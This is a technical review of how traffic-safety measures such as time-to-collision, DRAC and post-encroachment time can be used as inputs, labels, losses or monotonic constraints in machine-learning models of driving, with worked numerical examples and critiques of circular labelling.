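# Building Traffic-Safety Physics into Machine-Learning Models of Driving

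## What do traffic-safety measures capture, and where can they enter a learned model?

A neural network can closely fit the recorded accelerations of human drivers and still run into the vehicle ahead when it controls a simulated car.

Models of driving use the positions and speeds of road users to produce a forecast or a command for one vehicle. Traffic engineers run thousands of them together to simulate a motorway, and developers of automated vehicles use them to anticipate the cars around their own. The older models are equations with a few parameters and date back to experiments at General Motors in the 1950s. The newer ones are neural networks, functions with many adjustable weights that are tuned to match recorded examples. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no crashes, so training on them gives a network very little information about how crashes happen. Researchers therefore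 try to add knowledge from other fields about how a car can physically move and how safety research measures danger.

Safety researchers faced the same shortage of crash data long before machine learning. Since the 1970s, they have used surrogate safety measures, which are proxies for crash risk computed from vehicle motion. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying assumption that risk arises when the present situation will end in a collision unless somebody takes evasive action immediately. The measures differ mainly in how they project the present situation into the future.

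### The basic measures, on one example

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind another travelling at 15 m/s. The gap, g, is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, here 30 m. The closing speed, Δv, is the follower's speed, v, minus the leader's speed, here 5 m/s. It is positive when the gap is shrinking.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
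| Time headway | g / v | 30/20 = 1.5 s |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | g / Δv, if Δv > 0 | 30/5 = 6 s |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) | Δv² / (2g), if Δv > 0 | 25/60 = 0.42 m/s² |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | second vehicle's entry time − first vehicle's exit time | none (no crossing paths) |

Conventions vary, so it helps to check them before comparing numbers. *RACER* (Li, Halatsis and Stern, 2023) uses the opposite sign for relative speed. According to its documentation (*SSM Device*), the widely used traffic simulator SUMO subtracts the distance a driver keeps at standstill before logging the spacing.

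Time headway is the time the follower needs, at its present speed, to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now. It does not depend on the leader's speed, so the headway in the example would be 1.5 s whether the leader was pulling away or parked. According to the review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), authorities in several countries base both their advice to drivers and their fines on time headway.

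TTC is the distance between two vehicles divided by their relative speed, which assumes that both keep their present speeds. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), the United Nations rule for automatic emergency braking on buses and lorries, uses this definition. The review of criticality metrics defines TTC more generally as the shortest time until two road users touch under a chosen motion model, or infinity if their predicted paths never meet. The usual model is constant speed.

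DRAC is the constant deceleration at which the follower would match the leader's speed just as the gap closed. A follower that is faster by Δv and brakes at a constant rate d gains Δv²/(2d) on the leader before their speeds match. Setting that distance equal to the gap and solving for d gives DRAC = Δv²/(2 × gap). The formula assumes that the leader holds its speed and the follower starts braking immediately.

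Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to crossings and merges, where two paths share a patch of road called the conflict area. It is the time between the first vehicle leaving that area and the second entering it. If a turning car leaves at 4 s and another car enters at 6 s, the PET is 2 s. Because PET uses observed times instead of a forecast, it can be computed only after the encounter.

SUMO also extends TTC and DRAC to crossings. Suppose car B is 30 m from the conflict area at 10 m/s, and car A will leave the area in 4 s. B would arrive in 3 s, before A has left, so the TTC is 3 s. The DRAC is 1.25 m/s², the braking needed to delay B's arrival to 4 s. If A were instead going to leave in 2 s, both measures would be undefined.

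### What the numbers leave out

Combining two rows of the table gives DRAC = Δv / (2 × TTC), so two situations with the same TTC can require very different braking if their closing speeds differ. Regulation No 131 does not allow emergency braking to start until TTC has fallen to 3 s. At the example's closing speed of 5 m/s, TTC reaches 3 s at a gap of 15 m, and braking at 0.83 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. In the regulation's test, a lorry approaches a stationary car at 80 km/h. TTC then reaches 3 s at a gap of 67 m, and the lorry has to brake at 3.7 m/s².

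Neither measure includes reaction time. SUMO offers a modified DRAC that subtracts reaction time from the TTC before dividing. With a reaction time of 1 s, the example's DRAC rises only from 0.42 to 0.5 m/s², because 1 s is a small part of the 6 s TTC. At a TTC of 2 s and the same closing speed, the DRAC doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 m/s².

A braking leader matters far more. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists a measure that drops the steady leader, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration. It is the distance left between the vehicles if the leader brakes to a stop and the follower, after a reaction time at unchanged speed, does the same. Give both cars in the example 6 m/s² of braking and the follower a reaction time of 1 s. The leader stops in 18.75 m. The follower covers 20 m before it brakes and another 33.3 m while braking.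 That leaves 30 + 18.75 − 53.3 = −4.6 m, which means a collision, at about 7.4 m/s. A TTC of 6 s and a required deceleration of 0.42 m/s² give no hint of it. (Formulas for a safe following distance run the same accounting backwards and solve for the gap.)

When the follower is no faster than the leader, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, even if the follower is accelerating hard towards the car in front. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) found that the follower was no faster than the leader in 51.2% of 745,540 car-following frames, filmed from the air above one expressway site in Nanjing. The paper then projected an emergency from every frame, in which the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower keeps its current acceleration for 1 s before braking equally hard. The projection ended in a collision for 14.7% of all frames, and for 14.3% of the frames that a TTC threshold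 of 1.5 s would classify as safe. These collisions are hypothetical and the percentages depend on the assumed braking rates, but a good deal of everyday following seems to rely on the leader not braking hard.

Thresholds are another weakness, because the same value can be dangerous in one situation and harmless in another. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) notes that a TTC of 3 s can be dangerous at motorway speed but harmless in a cooperative lane change, and that a PET of 2 s may be risky for cars at an intersection but is common among cyclists. *AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the classic measures handle sideways movement poorly, which makes them less suitable for overtaking and lane changes.

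The directions of these measures are more reliable than their thresholds. In the table, a smaller gap never makes a following situation look safer, because headway and TTC fall and DRAC rises. The 2025 paper by Jiao and colleagues explicitly assumes that, within the same context, less spacing always means more risk. A designer can build this assumption into a model without trusting any particular threshold.

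### What the models take in and put out

A car-following model is a function with three inputs and one output:

acceleration = f(gap, relative speed, own speed)

Li and colleagues use this form, and so do most of the classical equations. To simulate a drive, a program applies the acceleration for a short time step, updates the state and calls the function again, as *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) describes. With a step of 0.1 s and an output of −0.42 m/s², the follower in the example slows from 20 to 19.96 m/s and the gap shrinks from 30 to 29.5 m, and the new speed and gap become inputs to the next call.

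A trajectory predictor takes the recent track of every nearby vehicle, often with a map, and outputs each vehicle's future positions over the next few seconds. Because drivers have choices, most predictors return several possible futures with a probability for each. The network of Wu and colleagues takes the past coordinates of the surrounding vehicles, plus the state and possible control inputs of the car making the prediction. For each surrounding vehicle, it returns a fixed number of futures whose probabilities sum to one.

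A car-following model moves its vehicle along a lane, so it cannot produce an impossible turn, but it can produce a collision or an acceleration no engine could deliver. A predictor that outputs only coordinates can produce both of these errors and also impossible turns, since nothing guarantees that a car could drive from one point to the next.

### How researchers score them

The usual score for accelerations is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded values at N moments.

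RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted − recorded)² )

RMSE has the same units as the predicted quantity and gives large errors extra weight, but it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If the recorded driver in the example brakes at 0.5 m/s², models that predict braking of 0.9 m/s² and 0.1 m/s² have the same RMSE, because both are off by 0.4 m/s². Yet only the first model brakes harder than the 0.42 m/s² the situation requires.

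The standard score for predicted trajectories is displacement error, the straight-line distance in metres between the predicted and true positions. Papers report its average over all time steps (average displacement error) or its value at the last step (final displacement error). When a model predicts several trajectories, benchmarks often score only the one closest to the true trajectory, so the others can pass through a guardrail without affecting the score.

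How the model gets its inputs matters as much as the formula. In a one-step test, every input comes from the recording, so a mistake at one moment doesn't affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs determine its next inputs, so braking slightly late leaves a slightly smaller gap, a situation that may not appear in the training data.

Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, show how much the results of the two tests can differ, even for a formula rather than a neural network. They searched automatically for algebraic expressions that fit 4.8 million observations of drivers on two Californian freeways. The first round of search produced a two-term law, and a second added further terms, some containing TTC. The TTC terms raised the share of variance explained in the one-step test from 28.8% to 31.3%. In simulations of up to 30 s behind recorded leaders, however,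 the two-term law crashed in 3.5% of runs and the longer formula in 44.5%, more often than a car that simply held its speed (34.4%). The paper calls this test open-loop because the leader follows its recording, but the important feature is that the follower's outputs affect its own later speed and position. The researchers attribute the crashes to the training target. They fitted the formula to the acceleration drivers show 0.8 s later, and braking on that schedule is unsafe for a simulated car.

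Networks show a similar split between spacing accuracy and collision avoidance. *FollowNet* (2023), a benchmark built on five driving datasets, found that learned models had lower spacing error than two classical equations, but the equations, once calibrated, had no collisions, while the ordinary networks did. Not all equations avoid collisions, however. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) simulated five equations over 60 recorded sequences. The three with an enforced minimum distance never hit the vehicle ahead, and the two without one collided in two of the sequences. The paper suggests that the missing minimum distance may be the reason.

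### Where the knowledge can enter

A designer can add safety knowledge at five places, and they differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

| Place | What it could mean for the example | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Supply the TTC of 6 s alongside gap and speeds | No guarantee; training may leave the input unused |
| Labels | Mark the frame "no conflict" because TTC exceeds 1.5 s | No guarantee; the network also learns the measure's blind spots |
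| Loss | Penalise a model that accelerates more when the 30 m gap shrinks | Soft |
| Architecture | Restrict the weights so that such a response cannot occur | Hard |
| Output limits | Cap acceleration, or override it when TTC gets too low | Hard, for the quantity limited |

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. A soft constraint adds a term to it:

loss = data error + λ × violation

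The rational driving constraints are three sign conditions on acceleration. It should not rise with the vehicle's own speed, fall as the gap grows, or fall as the leader's speed relative to the follower rises. For the first condition, the violation can be the slope of acceleration against speed where that slope is positive, and zero elsewhere. Li and colleagues put all three conditions into the loss, each with its own weight. They compare this with an older approach, a physics loss, which is a weighted sum of the network's deviations from the data and from a car-following equation.

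In both cases, training trades off following the rule against accuracy. If λ is small and breaking the rule improves accuracy enough, the network will break it. The penalty also applies only at the states where training evaluates it, and the network can behave differently at gaps or speeds it has rarely encountered, where a safety rule would be most useful.

Training cannot trade a hard constraint off against fit to the data. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) gives two compact constructions. In the first, every weight in a network is positive and every activation function (the fixed nonlinear step between layers) is strictly increasing, so the output must rise with each input, whatever positive values the weights take. The second flips the sign of the output, so it must fall as each input rises.

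The other construction fixes end points. Traffic speed should equal the free-flow speed v_free on an empty road and zero in a complete jam. Let ρ be the traffic density, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and φ(ρ) the output of any network. Then

speed = ρ(1 − ρ) φ(ρ) + (1 − ρ) v_free

is correct at both ends for every possible φ, because the network's term vanishes there. The paper is frank about the limits. Between the end points the predicted speed can still exceed v_free or go negative, and the monotonic construction cannot simply be bolted on to prevent it.

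A hard constraint guarantees only the property it states. A model that outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² in every situation satisfies the three rational driving constraints, because all its slopes are zero, but in the example it hits the leader after 4.2 s.

Output limits are similar. Abassi and colleagues added a rule to their crash-prone formula that required braking at 2 m/s² or more whenever TTC fell below 1.5 s. Crashes dropped from 44.5% to 2.5% of runs. Some may remain because the minimum braking is too weak at high closing speeds. At a TTC of 1.5 s, the required deceleration (DRAC) is Δv/3, where Δv is the closing speed, so braking at 2 m/s² is insufficient above 6 m/s, even if the leader holds its speed.

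### Predicting people and choosing actions

The same safety knowledge may help a model that plans driving and harm one that predicts it. A planner chooses what a vehicle should do, and safety measures suit that task. The review of criticality metrics lists minimising a metric as a planning objective, monitoring it during the drive, and using it to choose a fallback manoeuvre. A predictor has to forecast what other people will do, including unsafe behaviour such as driving 10 m behind a lorry at motorway speed.

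If Laughter's count is right and roughly one frame in seven of real car-following would end in a collision under hard braking, a predictor whose architecture excludes such states must be wrong about those frames. It would predict that the tailgater drops back, and an automated car relying on that forecast might move into a gap that never opens.

*NOVA* also shows that a model can avoid crashes and still describe drivers poorly. It calibrates the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following equation with a built-in safety term. The model almost never crashed, though the reported rate of 0.01% of runs is hard to reconcile with a test on 100 vehicles. Its speed error after 30 s was 9.15 m/s, against 5.45 m/s for the two-term law, and it predicted one-step accelerations less accurately than always guessing the average.

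A safety rule can also improve prediction, though. The braking override that reduced crashes also reduced the longer formula's speed error at 30 s from 8.92 to 5.30 m/s, the lowest of any model in the test. This is probably because real drivers also brake when a collision is 1.5 s away, so the rule corrected the model in a situation where drivers and safety engineers agree. A rule that enforced a generous following distance would intervene in ordinary driving, where drivers and safety engineers often disagree.

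Knowledge about what a vehicle can physically do carries much less of this risk. A minimum turning radius limits reckless and careful drivers equally, so a predictor can use it without misdescribing either, provided the value fits the vehicle. Applying a bus's turning radius to a motorcycle would rule out manoeuvres that riders make every day.

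## How should time-to-collision and related measures be given to a model?

Raw time-to-collision (TTC) is a poor input to a model, and its inverse is usually better. It is much less certain that either helps a model that already has the gap between vehicles and their speeds, partly because many experiments define danger using the same quantities that the network receives as inputs.

### Why raw TTC misleads a model

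In the running example, a car at 20 m/s follows 30 m behind a leader at 15 m/s, so the TTC is 6 s. If the leader were travelling at 19 m/s, the TTC would be 30 s, and at 19.9 m/s it would be 300 s. At 20 m/s the formula divides by zero, and at 25 m/s it returns −6 s.

*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) derives TTC by writing the gap as a function of time and solving for when it is zero, which explains the negative value. With the leader at 25 m/s, the gap after t seconds is 30 + 5t, which is zero at t = −6. At these speeds the cars would have touched six seconds ago, so there is no risk of collision.

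TTC is negative when the leader is pulling away, but a network receives only the number. If it has learned that lower TTC means more danger, it will rank a TTC of −6 s as more dangerous than one of 0.5 s. It will rank a leader pulling away at 0.1 m/s, with a TTC of −300 s, as the most dangerous of the three.

Very large TTC values, which occur when two vehicles travel at nearly the same speed, cause a separate problem. Designers usually standardise inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If these large values push the standard deviation to 100 s, the difference between TTCs of 1.5 s and 3 s, the range containing most danger thresholds, shrinks to 0.015 units. TTC is also undefined for most observations of ordinary car-following, according to *SevDiff* (2026), which generates artificial near-crash trajectories.

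### Inverse TTC and the alternatives

Inverse TTC is the closing speed divided by the gap, so the example gives 5/30 = 0.17 per second. The table compares it with other encodings at a fixed gap of 30 m.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Raw TTC (s) | TTC capped at 10 s | Natural log of TTC | Inverse TTC (per s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 3.40 | 0.033 |
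| 0.1 | 300 | 10 | 5.70 | 0.003 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | undefined | 0 |
| −5 | −6 | 10 | undefined | −0.17 |

Only inverse TTC puts all six rows in the right order, and it passes smoothly through zero at equal speeds. A model needs this consistent order if its output must move in only one direction as an input increases.

Inverse TTC still has two weaknesses. When the gap is opening, the effect of distance reverses: a leader pulling away at 5 m/s scores −0.17 at 30 m and −0.08 at 60 m, so the larger gap looks more dangerous. *SevDiff* avoids this by replacing negative closing speeds with zero, but that also erases the difference between a leader that pulls away and one that keeps pace. Inverse TTC also shares TTC's failure to detect close following at equal speeds, which *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) counts among TTC's major shortcomings,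 so the model needs the gap or the time headway as well.

Capping TTC can put risks in the wrong order if the cap doesn't apply to every value. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026), a study of cut-ins, sets TTC to 10 s whenever the gap is not closing but puts no cap on closing pairs. At a 30 m gap, a closing speed of 1 m/s therefore gives 30 s and equal speeds give 10 s, which makes the slowly converging pair look safer. Applying the cap to every value would fix this. The formula also assigns 10 s, with the note "no collision risk", when the gap is zero or negative. During a cut-in, that can mean the cars are side by side, so overlapping vehicles need a separate code.

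A missing-value flag is a second input that equals 1 when TTC is undefined and 0 otherwise. It lets the network learn a separate response for pairs that are not closing. However, the output may jump at equal speeds, where nothing physical changes abruptly. A log scale keeps detail at short TTCs and compresses long ones, but the logarithm is undefined for zero and negative numbers, so it also needs a cap or a flag.

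The form of TTC matters less for decision trees, which split each input at a threshold and so use only the order of its values. When two road users are closing on each other, raw, logged and inverse TTC all allow the same splits.

DRAC, the braking needed to avoid a crash, is naturally zero when no braking is needed. Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, a network that flags conflicts at signalised intersections, use zero wherever DRAC is undefined. But their formula squares the relative velocity, which discards its sign. Unless a separate check removes pairs that are moving apart, a leader pulling away at 5 m/s gets the same DRAC, 0.42 m/s², as a leader at the same gap that the follower is approaching at 5 m/s.

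### Paths that meet at an angle

Ordinary TTC treats both vehicles as points on one line. That suits rear-end collisions, as *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) explains, but not sideswipes or crossings. Two-dimensional TTC uses the vehicles' outlines and velocity vectors. *Data-Driven Semi-Supervised Machine Learning with Safety Indicators for Abnormal Driving Behavior Detection* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates it by dividing the distance between the two outlines, measured along the direction of relative velocity, by the relative speed. The result is infinite if the vehicles are moving apart or their outlines would never touch.

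Suppose car A drives east and car B drives north, both at 10 m/s, and each is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The centre of each car is 20 m from the point where their paths cross. Their relative speed is 14.1 m/s and their outlines are 23.8 m apart along the direction of relative motion, so the TTC is 1.7 s. If B starts 26.2 m from the crossing point instead, its front corner hits A's rear corner after 2.3 s. If B starts 26.4 m away, it passes behind A and the TTC is infinite.

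So a 20 cm difference in position changes TTC from an urgent value to infinity. Inverse TTC replaces infinity with zero, but it still jumps from 0.43 to 0. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, using a collision from a simulated dataset. When they shifted one car's path sideways in small steps, a TTC-based score dropped from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 cm apart. A designer can reduce the problem by also giving the model the closest distance the vehicles are predicted to reach, which distinguishes a near miss from a wide one.

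Projecting vehicle motion in more geometric detail does not necessarily make TTC a better risk score. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of TTC that project both vehicles forward, one assuming they continue their present turns and the other assuming no turning. They measured how well each version separated collisions from safe cases by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe case (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.685 with turning and 0.684 without.

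The motion assumed in calculating time-to-collision (TTC) may matter more. Wu and colleagues compared constant-speed TTC with a version that predicted how the vehicles would interact. The constant-speed version placed some predicted collisions beyond a five-second decision window, while the interaction-based version gave earlier warnings. Those earlier warnings are an improvement only if the predicted interactions are right.

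### How measurement errors pass into TTC

*Experimental Analysis of Safety Application Reliability in V2V Networks* (2020) studies cars that learn each other's positions by radio. Delayed and lost messages cause position errors, and the error in TTC equals the position error divided by the relative speed. A position error of 1 m therefore changes TTC by 0.2 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s and by 2 s at 0.5 m/s.

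An error in closing speed changes TTC more when the closing speed is low, because the sensitivity of TTC to closing speed is the gap divided by the closing speed squared. Raiyn (2025) points out this relationship in *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics*. The next table shows how an error of 0.5 m/s in either direction changes TTC at a gap of 30 m.

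| True closing speed | True TTC | Measured TTC | Measured inverse TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6 s | 5.5 to 6.7 s | 0.15 to 0.18 per s |
| 0.5 m/s | 60 s | 30 s to infinity | 0 to 0.03 per s |

A slightly larger speed error in the bottom row would make the measured TTC negative. The inverse of TTC is off by only 0.017 per second in both rows, because its error is the speed error divided by the gap.

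Inverse TTC also has a weakness, which is that it is sensitive to gap errors when the gap is short. At a true gap of 3 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s, a gap error of up to 1 m in either direction puts the measured value between 0.25 and 0.5 per second. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) found this sensitivity in recordings of American freeways. Two ways of measuring the same traffic gave similar distributions of gaps but clearly different distributions of inverse TTC, and for some data points they gave TTC opposite signs.

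Camera systems are especially vulnerable to distance errors, because many of them estimate speed from successive distances. Phillips, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video*, calculate relative velocity this way at roughly five frames per second. At that rate, a 20 cm error in one distance causes a 1 m/s error in closing speed. In the running example, the estimated TTC would then be anywhere from 5 to 7.5 s.

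Smoothing and filtering help, though filtering discards some data. Islam and Das smoothed their camera tracks, removed short or physically implausible ones, and kept 1.3 million of about 13.5 million observations. *HIA-GAT* (Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2026), a network that flags risky moments on freeways, computes TTC only when the closing speed exceeds 0.15 m/s. It also clips extreme values when calculating the statistics used to standardise its inputs, so that a few outliers don't determine the scale.

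### Do engineered measures add anything?

In principle, TTC adds no new information if the model already has the gap and both speeds. It can still make learning easier, since a small network or a linear model may struggle to learn division from limited data. Two-dimensional TTC can also add information that the other inputs lack, such as vehicle size or a neighbour's direction of travel. An ablation, which trains the same model with and without TTC, can test whether it helps.

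Dong and colleagues report the most striking result. They trained three detectors on normal driving from CitySim, a set of American drone recordings, and tested them on 11,480 abnormal and 3,638 normal samples. The table shows the share of samples each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Position, speed and heading | Plus acceleration and distance | With two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
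| Hierarchical extreme learning machine (a layered neural network) | 94.7% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Isolation forest | 57.9% | 43.9% | 96.2% |
| Robust covariance | 33.4% | 33.5% | 95.7% |

These jumps are hard to interpret. Calling every sample abnormal would score 75.9%, and two of the detectors scored below that until they received TTC. The researchers labelled behaviour as abnormal largely by thresholds on acceleration and distance, yet supplying those two quantities hardly helped robust covariance and made the isolation forest worse. It is therefore odd that TTC helped so much. A filler value for infinite TTC that occurs more often in one class could produce such a jump, but this is a guess. The article is also inconsistent about whether the last setting keeps acceleration and distance or replaces them with TTC.

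*HERMES* offers a better-controlled comparison. Islam and Das trained each variant five times on recordings from an intersection in San Marcos, Texas. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which rewards finding conflicts without raising many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.14. With no information about pairs of road users, the network averaged 0.776. Adding distance and relative speed raised this to 0.807. Adding DRAC as well brought it to 0.792, and the full set of six pairwise features gave 0.799. The last three scores differ by about as much as scores vary between training runs, so DRAC probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The network could apparently derive what it needed from distance and relative speed.

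Other recent studies don't show the effect of TTC alone. Raiyn simulates a rule-based controller that uses TTC against several other controllers, but each has its own braking rules, and Raiyn doesn't test the same controller without TTC. *Minds on the Move* (2025) reports that removing driver-behaviour profiling from a trajectory predictor worsened short-term results by at least 19.8% on one freeway dataset and 30.7% on another. Because this removes a whole component, the figures don't show the effect of TTC or any other single measure.

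Luo and colleagues use physics as a starting estimate rather than as one input among many. Their formula for the time a driver needs adds reaction time, closing speed divided by available braking, and an allowance for uncertainty. A network can then scale the typical value down to half or up to double, and a second bounded correction adjusts the final risk score. On the simulated collisions, AUROC rose from 0.731 with the unadjusted formula to 0.793 with all the learned adjustments. Every version in that comparison contains the formula, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned model does better with the formula than without it.

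On this evidence, a designer with clean data on gaps and speeds should supply those first. Inverse TTC is easy to add and worth testing, especially with a simple model or a small dataset, but an improvement as large as the one on CitySim is unlikely.

### When the label contains the answer

Researchers often label moments as dangerous when TTC or post-encroachment time (PET) falls below a threshold. If the model can calculate the same measure from its inputs, the labels are circular, and the model can score well just by recovering the threshold. This often explains high scores in this field.

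*HERMES* clearly shows how a label can leak through other inputs. Islam and Das label a frame as a conflict when two vehicles have a TTC below 3 s and are less than 5 m apart, with a 3 m limit for a vehicle and a pedestrian. They leave TTC out of the inputs to avoid leaking the label, but they keep distance and relative speed, and they calculate TTC by dividing distance by relative speed. The extra filters in the labelling rule use relative speed, heading and distance, which the network also receives. They also calculate the label from the same eight frames they give the network.

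A short script could therefore reproduce nearly all the labels without learning. The network's AUROC of 0.990 mostly measures how well it reconstructed the rule. It scored 0.975 at an intersection in Michigan without retraining, but this is weaker support than it looks because the researchers applied the same rule there. Islam and Das acknowledge part of this when they write that the model learns from "the kinematic basis of conflict formation" and not from fully independent features.

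Circular labels don't always produce near-perfect scores. Malazizi and colleagues also label frames by TTC and PET thresholds and give the network closing speed and distance, but their average AUROC was 0.835 on one Californian freeway and 0.867 on another. The network has to detect one dangerous pair among up to 200 vehicles, and PET depends on earlier positions that a single frame doesn't contain.

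The label can also leak through the choice of inputs. *Deep Learning-Based Risk Classification for Gap Acceptance Decisions at Unsignalized Intersections* (Jahan, 2026) classifies accepted gaps as critical (PET of 1 s or less) or not, using only data from the three seconds before the driver enters, so the inputs precede the outcome. But Jahan selects the other vehicle in each event by finding the one with the lowest PET, which nobody could know in advance.

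Jahan's neural networks reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on held-out events from the all-way stop where they were trained, but the best model reached only 0.647 at a T-junction. Jahan attributes the drop to the different road layout, but the labels also changed. Jahan measured PET over an area of about 612 m² at the all-way stop and 42 m² at the T-junction, and had to assume how long each crossing took at the T-junction. The T-junction had only 45 events, so 0.647 is hard to distinguish from chance.

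### How to test for circular labels

The first check is whether a formula or a shallow decision tree can reproduce the label from the network's inputs. If either does so nearly as well as the network, the network's score is weak evidence that it can predict danger.

*Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) automates a version of this check for crash records. Before training, it drops any field with a value that exceeds two thresholds, one for the share of records with that value that are positive and one for the share of all positive records that have that value. A field recording "animal" as the first harmful event would be dropped because it gives the same information as the label. For driving data, the check has to cover combinations of fields, because a method that examines them one at a time, as this one does, could keep both distance and relative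 speed, which together give TTC.

Inputs should end before the period that determines the label begins, and later information should not be used to choose which vehicles or events enter the dataset.

The most convincing test is to score the same model against labels that don't come from its inputs. Luo and colleagues retrained an older model that uses TTC sequences and tested it on two simulated datasets. Its AUROC was 0.990 on the dataset where overlap between the vehicles' outlines defined both the TTC and the collision label, but 0.662 against the other dataset's own collision records. The drop is a good reason to distrust the 0.990, although circularity may not explain all of it, because the datasets differ in other ways and other methods also scored lower on the collision records.

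Human judgement is another source of labels. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) feeds DRAC and other motion features to a network that predicts how risky people rated a situation. The ratings don't come from a DRAC threshold, so the network can't score well merely by recovering one. However, people may misjudge the chance of a crash.

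## How can a model be forced to respond in the right direction?

A network that receives the gap and both speeds can still learn to accelerate when the gap shrinks, if that response fits noisy recordings slightly better. A monotonic constraint prevents this. Researchers developed most of the methods below for credit scoring, particle physics and other fields unrelated to driving, so most of the evidence about their drawbacks comes from those fields too.

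### What the constraint requires

Write the model as f(x, z), where x is one input and z stands for all the others. The model is increasing in x if

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′, for every value of z

and decreasing in x if the first inequality points the other way. This is the definition in XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a documentation page for a popular library of decision-tree models. Both versions allow the output to stay level. Partial monotonicity means that only some of the inputs carry a constraint.

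| Output | Increasing in | Decreasing in | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's acceleration | Gap; leader's speed relative to the follower | Own speed | Lane, vehicle type |
| Probability of braking | Closing speed | Gap | Time of day |
| Probability of crossing ahead of an approaching car | Time until that car arrives | Width of the road to cross | Number of people waiting |

The first row contains the rational driving constraints. An input belongs in the last column whenever the direction of its effect is in doubt, because a constraint with the wrong sign forces the model to get that effect wrong.

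### Decision trees

A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to sort examples into final groups, called leaves, and makes the same prediction for every example in a leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. If every tree's output falls or stays level as the gap grows, their sum does too, so the library can enforce the constraint one tree at a time.

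Take a single tree that predicts the probability of braking from the gap. The data fall into four ranges with equal numbers of records.

| Gap | Share braking in the data | Leaf value, midpoint bound | Leaf value, looser bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 m | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 15 to 30 m | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30 to 60 m | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Over 60 m | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The tree first splits at 30 m. The average is 0.60 on the near side and 0.20 on the far side, which is the right order, so the algorithm keeps the split. If the order were reversed, the algorithm would reject the split.

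The tree then splits the near side at 15 m and the far side at 60 m. Both new splits are in the right order, but braking would now be more likely at 40 m (0.35) than at 20 m (0.30). Ordering the two sides of each split is not enough, according to a comment in the test code of scikit-learn, another widely used library. Scikit-learn therefore adds a bound at 0.40, the midpoint of the first two averages. Every later leaf on the near side must be at least 0.40 and every later leaf on the far side at most 0.40, even if the tree then splits by another input such as road surface. The bound raises the leaf that covers 20 m from 0.30 to 0.40.

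That correction is larger than the data require. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) replaces the midpoint with the values on the other side of the split and updates the bounds as the tree grows. In the example, the lowest near-side leaf is 0.30, so the third leaf drops from 0.35 to 0.30 and the second keeps its value. A slower version stores separate bounds for different parts of each leaf and can take up to twice as long. Auguste and colleagues also penalise constrained splits near the top of a tree, because an early one restricts most of the leaves below it. On census data about income, their best method had up to 1% lower loss than the LightGBM library of the time early in training and about 0.1% lower loss later, so the midpoint rule did little harm there.

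The guarantee covers every possible input, including gaps longer than any in the data. But it allows the response to stay flat, and a tree model's output changes only in steps. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, found that the scores of constrained trees went flat under conditions more extreme than the training data, while a strictly increasing network kept ranking cases. A tree model of braking could likewise respond identically to all closing speeds above the highest recorded one. Its output can also jump when the gap crosses a threshold, which is awkward for a model that commands acceleration. The constraint usually adds little computation, though XGBoost's documentation warns that its faster training methods may produce needlessly shallow trees, because they consider few candidate splits and the constraint can eliminate all of them.

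Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the loss of accuracy by training tree models with and without constraints on five credit datasets. The constraints reduced AUROC by at most 2.9%, and by 0.2% or less on the two largest datasets. The worst case was a set of Polish bankruptcy records, where 41 of the 64 inputs were constrained and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got about 13% worse. For a braking model, the worse Brier score is more worrying than the drop in AUROC, because a planner would use the probability itself and not just the ranking that AUROC measures.

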